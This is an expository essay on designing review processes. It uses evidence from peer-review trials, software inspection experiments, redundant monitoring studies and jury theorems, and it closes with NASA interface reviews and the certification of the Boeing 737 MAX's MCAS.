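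The checklist result is harder to interpret because the journal only suggested using a checklist and never asked whether reviewers had done so. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested clearer instructions. Journals emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, and asked them to check each one. In 243 published trial reports, authors adequately reported an average of 69% of these items when reviewers got the email and 67% when they didn't. In 178 published trial protocols, the average was 46% in both groups. Some reviewers may have pointed out omissions that authors never fixed, but giving ordinary reviewers one more thing to check probably won't improve papers much.

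### Librarians at the BMJ journals

A systematic review tries to find and combine all the studies on a question, so a poor literature search can undermine it. Librarians are experts in such searches. Rethlefsen, Schroter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types*, randomly assigned 400 manuscripts at three BMJ journals to the usual peer review, either alone or with a librarian also invited to review.

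Of the revised manuscripts, 76 were in the librarian group and 90 in the other. Assessors found that 6.6% of the first group and 2.2% of the second met all the main criteria for reporting a search. That difference could be due to chance, and the risk of bias in the searches was almost the same in both groups. But editors had rejected 98 manuscripts in the librarian group after review, compared with 70 in the other, a difference in rejection rate of 13.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 23.8).

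Rethlefsen and colleagues conclude that inviting librarians did not improve the searches or how authors reported them, though it may have led to more rejections. Three of them manage the database that supplied the librarians, so they had little reason to play down a benefit. Boudreau disagrees with their interpretation, arguing that a clear change in editors' decisions matters more than the lack of effect on a narrow measure of reporting. This is a fair point if review is meant to filter out bad papers.

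Boudreau also argues that the extra rejections could have hidden an improvement in reporting, because the researchers scored only the manuscripts that survived. But the rejections would more likely exaggerate an improvement. Suppose each group starts with 100 manuscripts, 50 of them with well-reported searches, and the librarians' comments lead editors to reject 20 of the badly reported ones. In the librarian group, 50 of the remaining 80 manuscripts, or 63%, are well reported, although no author has changed a word. In the trial, the librarian group's surviving manuscripts were not clearly better, which is evidence against a large improvement. The result also gives no sign that editors were rejecting the worst-reported searches, though so few manuscripts met the full standard that the measure could easily have missed this.

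The librarians may have found serious problems of other kinds. In *Librarian and Information Specialist Perceptions of Peer Reviewing Systematic Reviews*, a follow-up survey by Rethlefsen, Price and Schroter, the librarians reported commenting on research questions, plagiarism and conclusions as well as searches, and two-thirds thought they had influenced the editor. Or a third critical report may just give an editor another reason to reject a paper. Nobody scored the rejected manuscripts, so the trial can't show how many of the extra rejections were deserved.

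### Beginners with one task

The person doing a narrow check doesn't have to be an expert. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 people, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After online training, each checked one manuscript with a tool called COBPeer. For eight items, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, the tool listed what the authors should have reported. The reviewers also compared the trial's main outcome in the manuscript with the one in a public register, to see whether the authors had switched it.

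The researchers compared these answers with the reports that the journals' own reviewers, 2.5 per manuscript on average, had already written. Pairs of experienced researchers decided which items were incomplete. The beginners detected 86% of the incomplete items, and the journals' reviewers detected 20%.

The beginners also raised more false alarms. Specificity is the share of adequate items that a reviewer correctly leaves alone. It was 61% for the beginners and 77% for the usual reviewers, so out of every 100 items with nothing wrong, the beginners objected to 39 and the usual reviewers to 23. The counts below include the comparison with the register:

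| | Problems found, out of 421 | False alarms, out of 650 adequate items | Share of objections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners with COBPeer | 352 | 241 | 59% |
| Usual reviewers | 80 | 131 | 38% |

The beginners found 272 more problems but also raised 110 more false alarms, or about one extra per manuscript. This would be worthwhile for most editors. The usual reviewers objected to 19% of the inadequate items and 20% of the adequate ones, so their objections did not help identify which items needed work.

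The trade would be much worse if problems were rare. Suppose the beginners checked 1,000 items of which only 50 were inadequate. At the same rates, they would find about 42 of the problems and raise about 350 false alarms:

0.84 × 50 ≈ 42
0.37 × 950 ≈ 350

Someone would have to investigate more than eight false alarms for every real problem. If a careful design has few errors left, an organiser would need a check that raises fewer false alarms, or a quick way to dismiss mistaken objections.

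Specificity depended heavily on the question. When checking whether a manuscript gave the trial's registration details, the beginners found 89% of the omissions and correctly passed 95% of the adequate manuscripts. For harms to patients, they found 97% of the omissions but passed only 8% of the adequate manuscripts, so they were objecting to nearly everything. There was some sign of this in training, where everyone answered the practice questions on registration correctly but only 41% of the answers on harms were right. An organiser could use such a test to find and rewrite questions that people can't answer reliably before a real review.

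Some of the false alarms were probably real but minor omissions. Beginners had to mark an item incomplete if any detail on the tool's list was missing, whereas the experienced researchers did so only if the gap would seriously hinder someone trying to use the trial in a systematic review. A stricter definition of a problem might therefore remove many false alarms with the same reviewers.

Comparing the manuscript with the register is especially relevant to divided review, because a switched outcome is a cross-part error between the two. The beginners found 61% of the switches, and the usual reviewers found 11%. A narrow check can evidently catch a cross-part error if the organiser knows in advance which two places to compare. The beginners again raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 77% against 98% for the usual reviewers.

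### Expertise or extra attention

The trials with statisticians and librarians can't establish that specialists find more errors than other reviewers, because the manuscripts that received a specialist review also received one more review than the rest. If each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, two will catch it 51% of the time and three 66% of the time, so adding a statistician would help even if statisticians had no special ability. Cobo and colleagues acknowledge that their result could come from either the expertise or the extra reviewer.

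Their ratings improved most for quantitative methods, and study design was also among the largest gains, as one would expect from adding a statistician. But organisation and style improved too, and a third clinician might have helped with those. A better trial would compare two clinicians, three clinicians, and two clinicians plus a statistician.

*Librarians and information specialists as methodological peer-reviewers* (Ibragimova and Fulbright, 2024) compared individual reviewers' reports on the same 13 manuscripts, so an extra reviewer can't explain the differences. Librarians discussed the search strategy in 84% of their reports, and subject experts in 26%. Where librarians criticised part of a manuscript, the subject experts' comments on that part were positive in 24 of 51 cases and negative in only 6. When the two groups recommended different decisions, editors sided with the librarians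 nine times and with the subject experts three times. This is decent evidence that specialists notice different things, but the study was small and had no independent list of errors to show who was right.

The COBPeer results suggest that the task can matter more than expertise, since single beginners found far more reporting problems than groups of ordinary reviewers. The beginners had training and detailed prompts, knew they were taking part in research, and had nothing else to check. Chauvin and colleagues point out these differences, and their study can't show which mattered most. The single task is plausibly part of the explanation, since people in the software experiments often found more with a set task than with a general checklist.

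A later trial at *Medicina Clínica* combined expertise with a narrow task. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011), a senior statistician wrote an extra review listing only what was missing under published reporting guidelines. Of the 51 papers assigned this review, 43% improved in overall quality, compared with 20% of the 41 others. The average gain was inconclusive, at 0.25 on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54). The extra review seemed to help about as much when a statistician was already among the ordinary reviewers, which suggests that the narrow task helped beyond the expertise itself. The extra review took 69 minutes on average, including reading the paper.

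Authors were less willing to follow suggestions from the extra review than suggestions from the ordinary reviewers. Some omissions are hard to repair once a study is over. An author who never calculated how many patients the trial needed can admit this, but can't usefully do the calculation afterwards. This kind of check would be more useful before the research begins.

### Complete reports and sound studies

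Most of these studies measured how completely authors reported their work, but a complete report can describe a bad study. The fake migraine paper disclosed its midnight coin flips, so a reviewer who checked only whether it described the method of assignment might have approved it without recognising that the method was bad. Similarly, the experiments with statisticians don't show how many wrong calculations the statisticians caught.

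Complete reporting makes errors easier to find, since reviewers can't object to a poor randomisation method if the paper doesn't describe it. Chauvin and colleagues therefore propose a review in two stages. Early-career researchers would check the reporting first, and senior reviewers would then judge the science with the missing details filled in. This seems a sensible use of scarce experts, but Chauvin and colleagues note that it could lengthen reviews and should be tested in a randomised trial.

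### Why closer experts give lower scores

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided the problem of extra reviewers by varying who judged each proposal. They ran a grant competition at an American medical school, with 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly chosen proposals without knowing who had written them. Some of the researchers worked on closely related subjects and others in distant fields.

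Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Distance from a proposal's field accounted for a difference of up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Uncertainty alone would have made distant evaluators' scores more scattered, but no higher on average. Boudreau and colleagues also found that the patterns in the scores did not fit self-interest, such as marking down potential rivals. They think it more likely that experts notice more of both the strengths and the weaknesses in a proposal, and that the additional things they notice are mostly weaknesses. For example, an outsider can easily see why a new treatment would be valuable, but may miss a flaw in the experiment that someone in the field would catch.

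This explanation is plausible and fits the idea that specialists find more errors, but the evidence consists only of scores, with no list of real flaws to check the experts' judgment against. The researchers themselves describe the pattern as a bias. Experts could be noticing fatal problems, or giving too much weight to minor ones that only they can see.

The effect could also make a competition unfair. In a simulation, using only the closest experts' scores moved proposals by an average of more than 30 places in the ranking. A proposal that went to close experts would be at a disadvantage against one that went to outsiders, so an organiser should give every proposal a similar mix of both. Asking the experts to write down the specific flaws behind a low score would also help, because other people could then check whether those flaws are real.

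## Assigning several reviewers to the same work and combining what they find

An extra reviewer may help even if they have no special knowledge. The benefit depends largely on whether reviewers overlook the same errors, and also on what the organiser does when only one of them objects.

### What another reader adds

The average reviewer of the first BMJ paper reported 2.58 of its nine major errors, a detection rate of 28.7%. Call this rate p. A reviewer then misses any given error with probability 1 − p. If n reviewers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

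1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For three reviewers this gives 1 − 0.713³, or about 64%. Each additional reviewer can add only what the earlier ones missed, so the second adds 20 percentage points and the fourth adds 10.

The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding half of the errors and a 7.4% chance of finding the other half. The average is still 28.7%, so a single reviewer does as well as before, but three reviewers find only

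½ × (1 − 0.5³) + ½ × (1 − 0.926³) ≈ 54%

The gap widens as the organiser adds people:

| Reviewers | All errors equally easy | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 45% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% |
| 4 | 74% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 77% |

The reviewers in this example don't copy each other, but their misses are still correlated. An error that the first reviewer misses is more likely to be a hard one, so the second reviewer's chance of finding it falls from 29% to 22%.

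*N-Fold Inspection*, by Martin and Tsai, proposed that several independent teams inspect the same requirements document, and suggested that the method might suit mission-critical software. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) tested the idea in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* by giving nine teams a document with a known number of planted faults. Each team had three graduate students, according to *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000). The students read alone and then met in their teams, and a single moderator merged the nine lists. The average team found 35% of the faults, while all nine together found 78%.

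If the teams' findings had been independent, together they would have found

1 − 0.65⁹ ≈ 98%

The nine teams together missed 22% of the faults, about ten times as many as the formula predicts. Differences in skill between the teams can't explain this, because under the formula they would slightly raise the combined detection rate. More likely, some faults were very hard for every team, and Schneider and colleagues found that some classes of fault were harder to locate than others. A tenth team of similar students would probably have found few of the missed faults.

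A team with a different background or reading technique might have done better, though the evidence on techniques is mixed. In an N-fold experiment in *PBR vs. checklist* (2006), teams using perspectives found more defects than teams using checklists, and their findings overlapped less. But in the Lund records, mixing perspectives made almost no difference to the number of defects found.

### One, two or four reviewers at Lucent

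In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues tested repeated review on a live project at Lucent Technologies. The developers were writing a compiler for programmers working on a telephone switching system. Over 18 months, they carried out 88 inspections of pieces of code averaging about 300 lines.

For each inspection, the researchers randomly chose whether one or two teams would inspect the code and whether each team would have one, two or four reviewers. They ruled out two teams of four as too expensive. They drew the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. When there were two teams, the code's author had to either repair the defects the first team found before the second team started or wait until both had finished. Reviewers had no checklists or special roles. They read the code alone, looking for anything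 wrong, and then met.

| Arrangement | Inspections | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| One team of one | 7 | Fewer than one team of two |
| One team of two | 26 | No fewer than one team of four |
| One team of four (Lucent's usual method) | 13 | No more than one team of two |
| Two teams of one, no repair in between | 18 | No more than one team of two |
| Two teams of one, repair in between | 5 | No more than without the repair |
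| Two teams of two, no repair in between | 15 | No more than one team of two or one team of four |
| Two teams of two, repair in between | 4 | No more than without the repair, over the same period |

Early in 1995, the researchers and the project's managers dropped the single-reviewer inspections because they found too few defects. They also dropped both arrangements with repairs between inspections, because authors felt they were doing twice the work and the extra step revealed no more defects. With two teams of two, repairing between inspections also increased the typical time until the meetings were over from about 10 working days to 20. Porter and Votta, in *What Makes Inspections Work?*, attribute the delay to the time it took to schedule the second inspection.

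The effort an inspection took depended on the total number of reviewers, regardless of how the organisers grouped them. Porter and colleagues therefore suggest that a company could cut its teams from four reviewers to two and save effort without making inspections less effective.

The reviewers were professionals working on a real project, so the result is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the third and fourth reviewers were useless. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the researchers compared the number found per thousand lines. Reviewers found only three or four defects in a typical 300-line piece. With only 13 inspections by four people and 26 by two, chance could easily have hidden a 25% increase in defects found.

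The detailed figures are also puzzling. Before the meeting, reviewers in teams of four found as many defects each as reviewers in teams of two, and in a typical team no two people found the same defect, so four reviewers should have brought roughly twice as many defects to the meeting as two did. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger teams rejected more of the issues their members raised, and suspect that some of these were real defects. But Boodoo and colleagues point out that most of the issues raised at these meetings were not real defects, so it is unclear how much the larger teams lost by rejecting them.

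Boodoo and colleagues recommend larger teams. They had 16 professional designers inspect the same UML design, pooled their findings into simulated teams of 2 to 15, and weighed the cost of inspection against the cost of finding the defects later. They found no single best size, but two reviewers were far too few even under modest assumptions about later costs. If a missed defect is very expensive to find in testing, even a small chance of catching one more can justify adding another reviewer. The simulated teams held no discussions in which a defect could be dropped, which may be why they kept improving as they grew.

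Porter and Votta also describe a later analysis of the Lucent data. The size and function of the code, together with who reviewed it, explained 50% of the variation in how effective the inspections were, while the arrangement of the teams explained 3%. The 50% combines the effects of people and code, so we can't tell from it how much an organiser would gain by choosing better reviewers. But the results suggest that how well people read matters more than how the organiser groups them.

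### Relying on the other reviewer

A reviewer who knows that someone else will check the same pages may check them less carefully. Psychologists call this social loafing. The best evidence for this comes from the monitoring of automated systems, where organisations often assign a second person for safety.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system. Some checked alone and others with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, each pair's performance was no better than one person's. Participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals.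 An earlier experiment, described in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had a similar pattern, and people with partners again reduced their effort less when they expected individual feedback.

A 25% drop in effort would not always cancel the benefit of a second person. If it reduced a reviewer's detection rate from 28.7% to 21.5%, two independent reviewers would find

1 − 0.785² ≈ 38%

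of the errors. This is well below the 49% they would find at full effort but still above the 29% that one careful reviewer would find. For loafing on this scale to remove the whole gain, a person working alone would have to find about 89% of the failures, or partners would have to miss many of the same ones. Document reviewers usually find far less than 89%, so an organiser should expect loafing to cost part of the gain from a second reader, and probably not all of it.

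Reviewers in the Lucent experiment showed no sign of loafing as teams grew from two to four, since each found about as many defects in either case. But they recorded their findings on individual forms, and a researcher attended nearly every meeting to check that nobody added to them afterwards. This may have had the same effect as expecting feedback. Other organisers can do something similar with little effort by collecting each person's findings under their own name before anyone combines them, and later telling reviewers which errors they missed.

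### Acting on one objection or waiting for two

Once the lists are in, somebody has to decide which objections to act on. Suppose three independent reviewers each find 28.7% of the errors and also object to 10% of the passages that have nothing wrong with them. The organiser could act on every objection, or only on those that two reviewers share. The chance that at least two of the three object to an error is

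3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 20%

Replacing p with the 10% false-alarm rate gives the chance that at least two object to a correct passage, which is about 3%.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 29% | 10% |
| Any one of three objects | 64% | 27% |
| At least two of three object | 20% | 3% |
| All three object | 2% | 0.1% |

If the organiser acts only when at least two of three reviewers object, the three catch fewer errors than one reviewer would alone, but they also raise far fewer false alarms.

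Rules that reward agreement make more sense for ranking than for finding errors. Suppose three reviewers score a grant application 2, 2 and 8 on the NIH scale, where low scores are better. If they are all estimating its general promise, the 8 may come from a harsh reviewer, and the average of 4 is a reasonable compromise. But if the third reviewer gave an 8 because the application proposes ten times the safe dose of a drug, the other two scores are weak evidence about the dose, since those reviewers may never have compared it with the safety data. Averaging the scores would still count their failure to mention the dose as evidence that it is safe.

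When reviewers miss most errors, their silence is only weak evidence against a colleague's objection. Each of these reviewers says nothing about 71.3% of errors and 90% of correct passages, so one silent colleague multiplies the odds that an objection is right by 0.713 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.79. Two silent colleagues reduce the odds by a little over a third, which is not enough to justify discarding the objection.

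A follow-up check can often avoid the choice between missed errors and false alarms. Take a document with 100 passages, ten of them containing an error. If the organiser collects every objection, the three reviewers will flag about 6 real errors and 24 correct passages. Somebody then looks into each of these 30 or so reports and judges 90% of them correctly:

real errors kept: 0.9 × 6.4 ≈ 5.7
false alarms kept: 0.1 × 24.4 ≈ 2.4

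Requiring two objections would have kept 2 real errors and 2.5 false alarms. The follow-up check keeps nearly three times as many real errors and about the same number of false alarms, but investigating the reports takes time.

Combining several reviewers' findings works well when confirming an error is much easier than finding it. Anyone can compare two doses after a reviewer has pointed to the pages. It works less well for an objection such as "this approach is unlikely to succeed", which a second person can only agree or disagree with. It is also less worthwhile if errors are very rare, as the COBPeer calculation showed.

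### What jury theorems assume

Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem seems to support majority voting. If a question has a correct answer, jurors vote independently, and the average juror is right more than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right answer. *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2025) illustrates this with jurors who are each right 51% of the time. A jury of 100 reaches the wrong verdict about 38% of the time and ties another 8%. For a jury of 100,000, the chance of a wrong verdict is around one in ten billion.

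They use the theorem to argue that open review by many readers would sort papers by quality better than review by the few people a journal selects. They also prove two versions designed for peer review. In one, reviewers' scores vary randomly around the quality of the paper. If the variance of a single score is σ², the variance of the average of n scores is

σ² ÷ n

so the average becomes more reliable as reviewers join. In the other version, reviewers misjudge particular features of a paper, such as how far its results apply elsewhere, but their biases are random and tend to cancel out.

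Arvan and colleagues acknowledge that their argument would fail if journals picked more competent reviewers than open review attracts. Readers would then need to know how competent each reviewer was and give the better ones more weight. Arvan and colleagues doubt that journals do, partly because reviewers of the same paper agree so little.

Their subject is quality. The assumption that there is a correct answer fits errors better, because a calculation is usually either right or wrong. The assumption about competence fails badly. The average BMJ reviewer had a 29% chance of reporting a given major error, and when that chance is below 50%, adding reviewers makes a majority less likely to report it. A majority of three such reviewers would report 20% of the errors, a majority of five 15%, and a majority of nine only 8%. The majority would still be right about most passages, because most passages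 are correct and reviewers are right to report nothing. An organiser who measured only that kind of accuracy could think the review was going well while it missed nearly every error.

Majority votes work better for overall verdicts on papers as bad as the fake migraine one, which few reviewers recommended accepting.

Independence is also a problem. Arvan and colleagues mostly consider whether reviewers in an open system would influence one another. They cite studies in which prediction markets, where people can see what others think, were at least as accurate as separate surveys at forecasting whether experiments would replicate. This is some reassurance about influence, but keeping reviewers apart doesn't make their misses independent, as the nine student teams showed, and biases don't cancel out if everyone in a field shares them. Arvan and colleagues want to let outsiders review partly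 to counter such group-think. They would also publish the individual reviews alongside the average score. The individual reviews are more useful for finding errors, since a reader can look into a lone objection that the average would hide.

### Whether reviewers need to meet

Software reviewers have traditionally met to confirm each other's findings. Lawrence Votta studied design inspections at AT&T to test whether most defects first came to light through discussion at these meetings, as many people believed, and published the results in 1993. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, by McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, reports that only about 5% of the faults he studied first came up at the meeting. In the Lucent code inspections, 30% of the defects did.

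McCarthy and colleagues looked for an explanation by asking developers how they prepared. Some searched for faults before the meeting, while others read the code only to become familiar with it and left the search for later. Teams that included certain developers tended to have high gains at meetings. In the 40% of code inspections for which the researchers had usable notes, only 30% of the faults first found at a meeting came out of a visible discussion. People may have found many of the others simply because they were looking at the code a second time.

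To test this, the researchers divided 21 graduate students into seven teams of three. The teams reviewed the cruise control and water-level documents from the earlier scenario experiments, in two sessions of up to two and a half hours each. They used one of three methods:

- Read alone without taking notes, then search for faults together at a meeting.
- List faults alone, then meet to combine the lists and look for more.
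- List faults alone in both sessions and never meet.

Teams that never met found an average of 46% of the faults. Teams that listed faults before meeting found 23%, and teams that searched only at the meeting found 19%.

These averages exaggerate the advantage of not meeting, because four of the five reviews without a meeting were of the water-level document, where teams did better with every method. Comparing teams that reviewed the same document is fairer:

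| Document | No meeting | List faults, then meet | Search at the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level | 47% | 29% | 38% |
| Cruise control | 42% | 23% | 15% |

The teams that never met still did best on both documents, but there were only 13 reviews, and some of these figures come from a single team.

Other experiments support this result. Porter and Votta report that the advantage remained after 27 professional developers had also taken part, and that it came from the second session, where people searching alone found more new faults than teams did in meetings. *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared reviews with and without meetings, using 24 groups of three. Reviews with meetings cost significantly more but did not reveal significantly more defects. In *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, Porter and Johnson reanalysed their two separate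 sets of experiments in the same way and found very similar results. *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004) describes an experiment with 54 undergraduates in which teams that met reported fewer defects than were on the pooled lists of people who had not met.

Meetings do help to remove false alarms, as they did in both the 1998 and the 2004 experiments. Johnson and Tjahjono's participants also preferred having meetings. At Lucent, about half of the issues reviewers wrote down before a meeting were false alarms, compared with 22% of those teams recorded at the meeting. But another 60% of the recorded issues concerned coding style or readability, and only 18% were true defects. Porter and colleagues suggest leaving much of the style and readability checking to automated tools or agreed standards, which would give reviewers more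 time to look for real defects.

A team may not need a meeting to remove false alarms, because the author or another engineer can check written reports one at a time. Lucent later tried an online system with no meeting, in which authors could start repairs as soon as a reviewer posted a defect. Porter and Votta report that in early results this shortened inspections by about 25% with no apparent loss of effectiveness. However, reviewers could see one another's findings almost immediately, which might encourage them to follow a colleague's lead. It would also make estimates of the remaining defects unreliable if they were based on the overlap between reviewers' findings. Hiding the findings until every reviewer has submitted theirs would avoid both problems.

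For most reviews, it therefore seems better to spend the time on a second solo reading and to meet only about reports that the person checking them can't settle. Whoever rejects a report should write down why. Otherwise a reviewer who has found a real error but is tired of arguing can let it drop without anyone noticing.

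## Checking the connections between parts and the work as a whole

If the navigation and steering chapters measure angles in opposite directions, reviewers who each read only one chapter can miss the mismatch, no matter how many of them there are. To find it, someone has to read both chapters or compare each with a common description of how they fit together.

### Covering every pair of parts

Suppose a design has seven parts and the organiser gives each one to a different reviewer. Seven parts form 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 pairs, and nobody reads both halves of any of them. If each reviewer takes three parts instead, the organiser can make sure that somebody reads every pair:

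| Reviewer | Parts | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 | 1–4, 1–5, 4–5 |
| C | 1, 6, 7 | 1–6, 1–7, 6–7 |
| D | 2, 4, 6 | 2–4, 2–6, 4–6 |
| E | 2, 5, 7 | 2–5, 2–7, 5–7 |
| F | 3, 4, 7 | 3–4, 3–7, 4–7 |
| G | 3, 5, 6 | 3–5, 3–6, 5–6 |

Seven reviewers check three pairs each, and no pair appears twice, so together they cover exactly 21 pairs. This takes three times as much reading, because three people now read every part.

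The extra readers help more with local errors than with cross-part ones. In the 490-line code change that Baum and colleagues tested, reviewers found about 35% of each kind. At that rate, three independent readers would find about 73% of the local errors in a part (1 − 0.65³). But only one person is able to notice a contradiction between two parts, so the chance of finding it stays at about 35%.

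Some errors involve three parts. Suppose part 1 is a battery that supplies 100 watts, part 2 is a heater that needs 60 and part 4 is a radio that needs 50. The battery can run either device but not both at the same time. Reviewer A sees the battery and the heater, B sees the battery and the radio, and D sees the heater and the radio. All three can reasonably approve what they read. Seven parts form 35 groups of three, and under this assignment only seven of those groups have a reviewer who reads all three parts. Covering all 35 would take 35 reviewers if each still read three parts.

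The assignment also can't catch an error that involves something nobody listed as a part, such as the person who will operate the machine.

Three reviewers who each read all seven parts would do the same total reading and would cover every pair and every group of three. The assignment in the table is therefore useful only when nobody has the time or knowledge to judge the whole design.

Checking every pair also quickly becomes a lot of work. The 1,000 documents in the review of NASA's Space Launch System form 499,500 pairs. A reviewer who reads 50 documents covers 1,225 pairs, so covering them all would take at least 408 reviewers reading 50 documents each. But the documents in most pairs have little to do with each other, so engineers usually try to identify the connections that matter and check those.

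### Fixing the connections in writing

Engineers call a connection between two parts an interface. It may be a plug, a data format or a force that one component exerts on another. An interface control document records what each side must provide, much like the shared definitions that Google recommends between layers of code. If the aircraft's designers had written down that all angles run clockwise, the reviewer of the steering chapter could have found the error alone.

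The systems engineering rules of NASA (2023) require every project to have a process for managing its interfaces, partly because different contractors and teams often build the two sides. The rules also include guidance, which projects can adapt, on what to check at each major review:

| Review | What the project should show about its interfaces |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design | The definitions are as mature as the rest of the design |
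| Critical design | The interface documents are mature enough for building to start |
| System integration | The hardware needed to begin assembly matches those documents |
| Flight readiness | The interfaces work |

Each review has entrance criteria, which the project should meet before the review starts, and success criteria for judging the result. The project holds a critical design review when the design is ready, regardless of the scheduled date. By then, it should have finished the planned reviews of lower-level components and agreed on the success criteria with the review board. Reviewing components first lets specialists deal with many local errors, which leaves the board more time to review the design as a whole.

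To complete a review, the project and the board must agree on how to handle every reported discrepancy. They must also resolve their differences of opinion or have a plan for resolving them. Many of the criteria allow a plan instead of a finished solution. This is sensible when a review produces hundreds of comments, but it means a design can pass with known problems, and safety then depends on someone carrying out the plans.

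Under NASA's rules for managing space flight projects, in the text issued in December 2024, an independent Standing Review Board takes part in most major reviews. Its members have to follow conflict-of-interest procedures. The technical approach is one of six subjects the reviews assess, alongside such matters as cost, management and risk. (A list of directives from NASA gave these rules an expiry date of August 2026, so details may since have changed.)

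The Decision Authority still makes the final decision. For human space flight and projects costing more than $2 billion, that is NASA's associate administrator or a delegate. Nobody in that position can read the whole design, so the official can take responsibility for the decision but relies on others to notice how the parts affect one another.

A system-level safety assessment is meant to help check the connections between parts. Analysts start with something the whole vehicle does, such as keeping its nose level, and ask what would happen if that function failed or acted at the wrong time. They rate how serious the result would be and trace which combinations of parts and human actions could cause it. Starting from the function gives them a reason to follow it from one part to the next, however the organisation has divided the work.

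### How the Boeing 737 MAX changed during certification

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, then asked a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the flight controls. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

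Much of the story concerns the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilot. It changed several times:

1. In 2012, Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a new version of the existing 737. The rules for such versions require a fresh assessment of whatever has changed and whatever the changes affect. The rest can keep its earlier approval.
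2. Without help from software, the MAX might not have met the handling requirements at high speed. Boeing designed MCAS to change how the control column felt to the pilot in tight high-speed turns, and analysed the possible failures of this version, called Revision C.
3. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour as the aircraft approached a stall, the point where the wings lose lift. In Revision D, in early 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The furthest it could move the stabiliser in one activation rose from about 0.6 of a degree to 2.5 degrees.
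4. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it did not update the safety assessment when it added low speeds.
5. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 with Revision E. The review team found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

MCAS acted on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It relied on one sensor at a time and did not compare that sensor's reading with another sensor's. If the sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilot had corrected it.

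Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so by then it would have moved

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A full movement of 2.5 degrees would take about nine seconds. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because the pilot would restore the stabiliser after each.

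The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the figure, and cited a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the problem. Boeing's analysis also did not adequately allow for the other cockpit warnings that a false sensor reading could set off, which might distract the crew from the moving stabiliser. One reviewer could have confirmed that the stabiliser's speed was correct, and another that the four seconds matched the guidance, but the danger showed only when an analyst considered the sensor, the software and a surprised crew together.

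### Who assessed which piece

Several groups examined material related to MCAS, but each had an incomplete picture:

| Group | What it examined | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's system teams | The design and safety of their own systems | One safety assessment of MCAS as a complete function |
| Boeing's analysts of combined failures | The loss of one angle sensor while the other gave a wrong reading | The effect of MCAS when only one sensor was wrong |
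| FAA certification engineers | Summaries and revised documents from the older 737 | A clear account of what MCAS did, its inputs and its limits |
| FAA board on pilot training | Differences between the old and new aircraft | The description of MCAS, which Boeing had removed from the draft crew manual |

The analysts who studied combined failures chose the worst case they could think of for the sensors. They had already rated it catastrophic, so they didn't update their analysis when Boeing added MCAS. But the worst case is often much rarer than a milder one. Suppose each sensor independently fails on one flight in 100,000. Both will fail on one flight in 10 billion, while a failure of one particular sensor is 100,000 times as common. Double failures may be so rare that an aircraft is acceptably safe even if they can bring it down, but it may still be unsafe if a single failure can too.

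The documents made the gap hard to notice. Boeing had revised papers from the older 737, so the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. Some certification papers never mentioned that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. Important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

The rule for new versions of old aircraft also directed attention away from the sensors, because it focused on changes and the areas they affected. Boeing had not altered the sensors, and adding MCAS did not affect how they worked. But the sensors affected MCAS, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that assessors also consider "areas affecting a change".

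Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The review team thought the two versions differed enough that Boeing should have pointed out the differences to the FAA.

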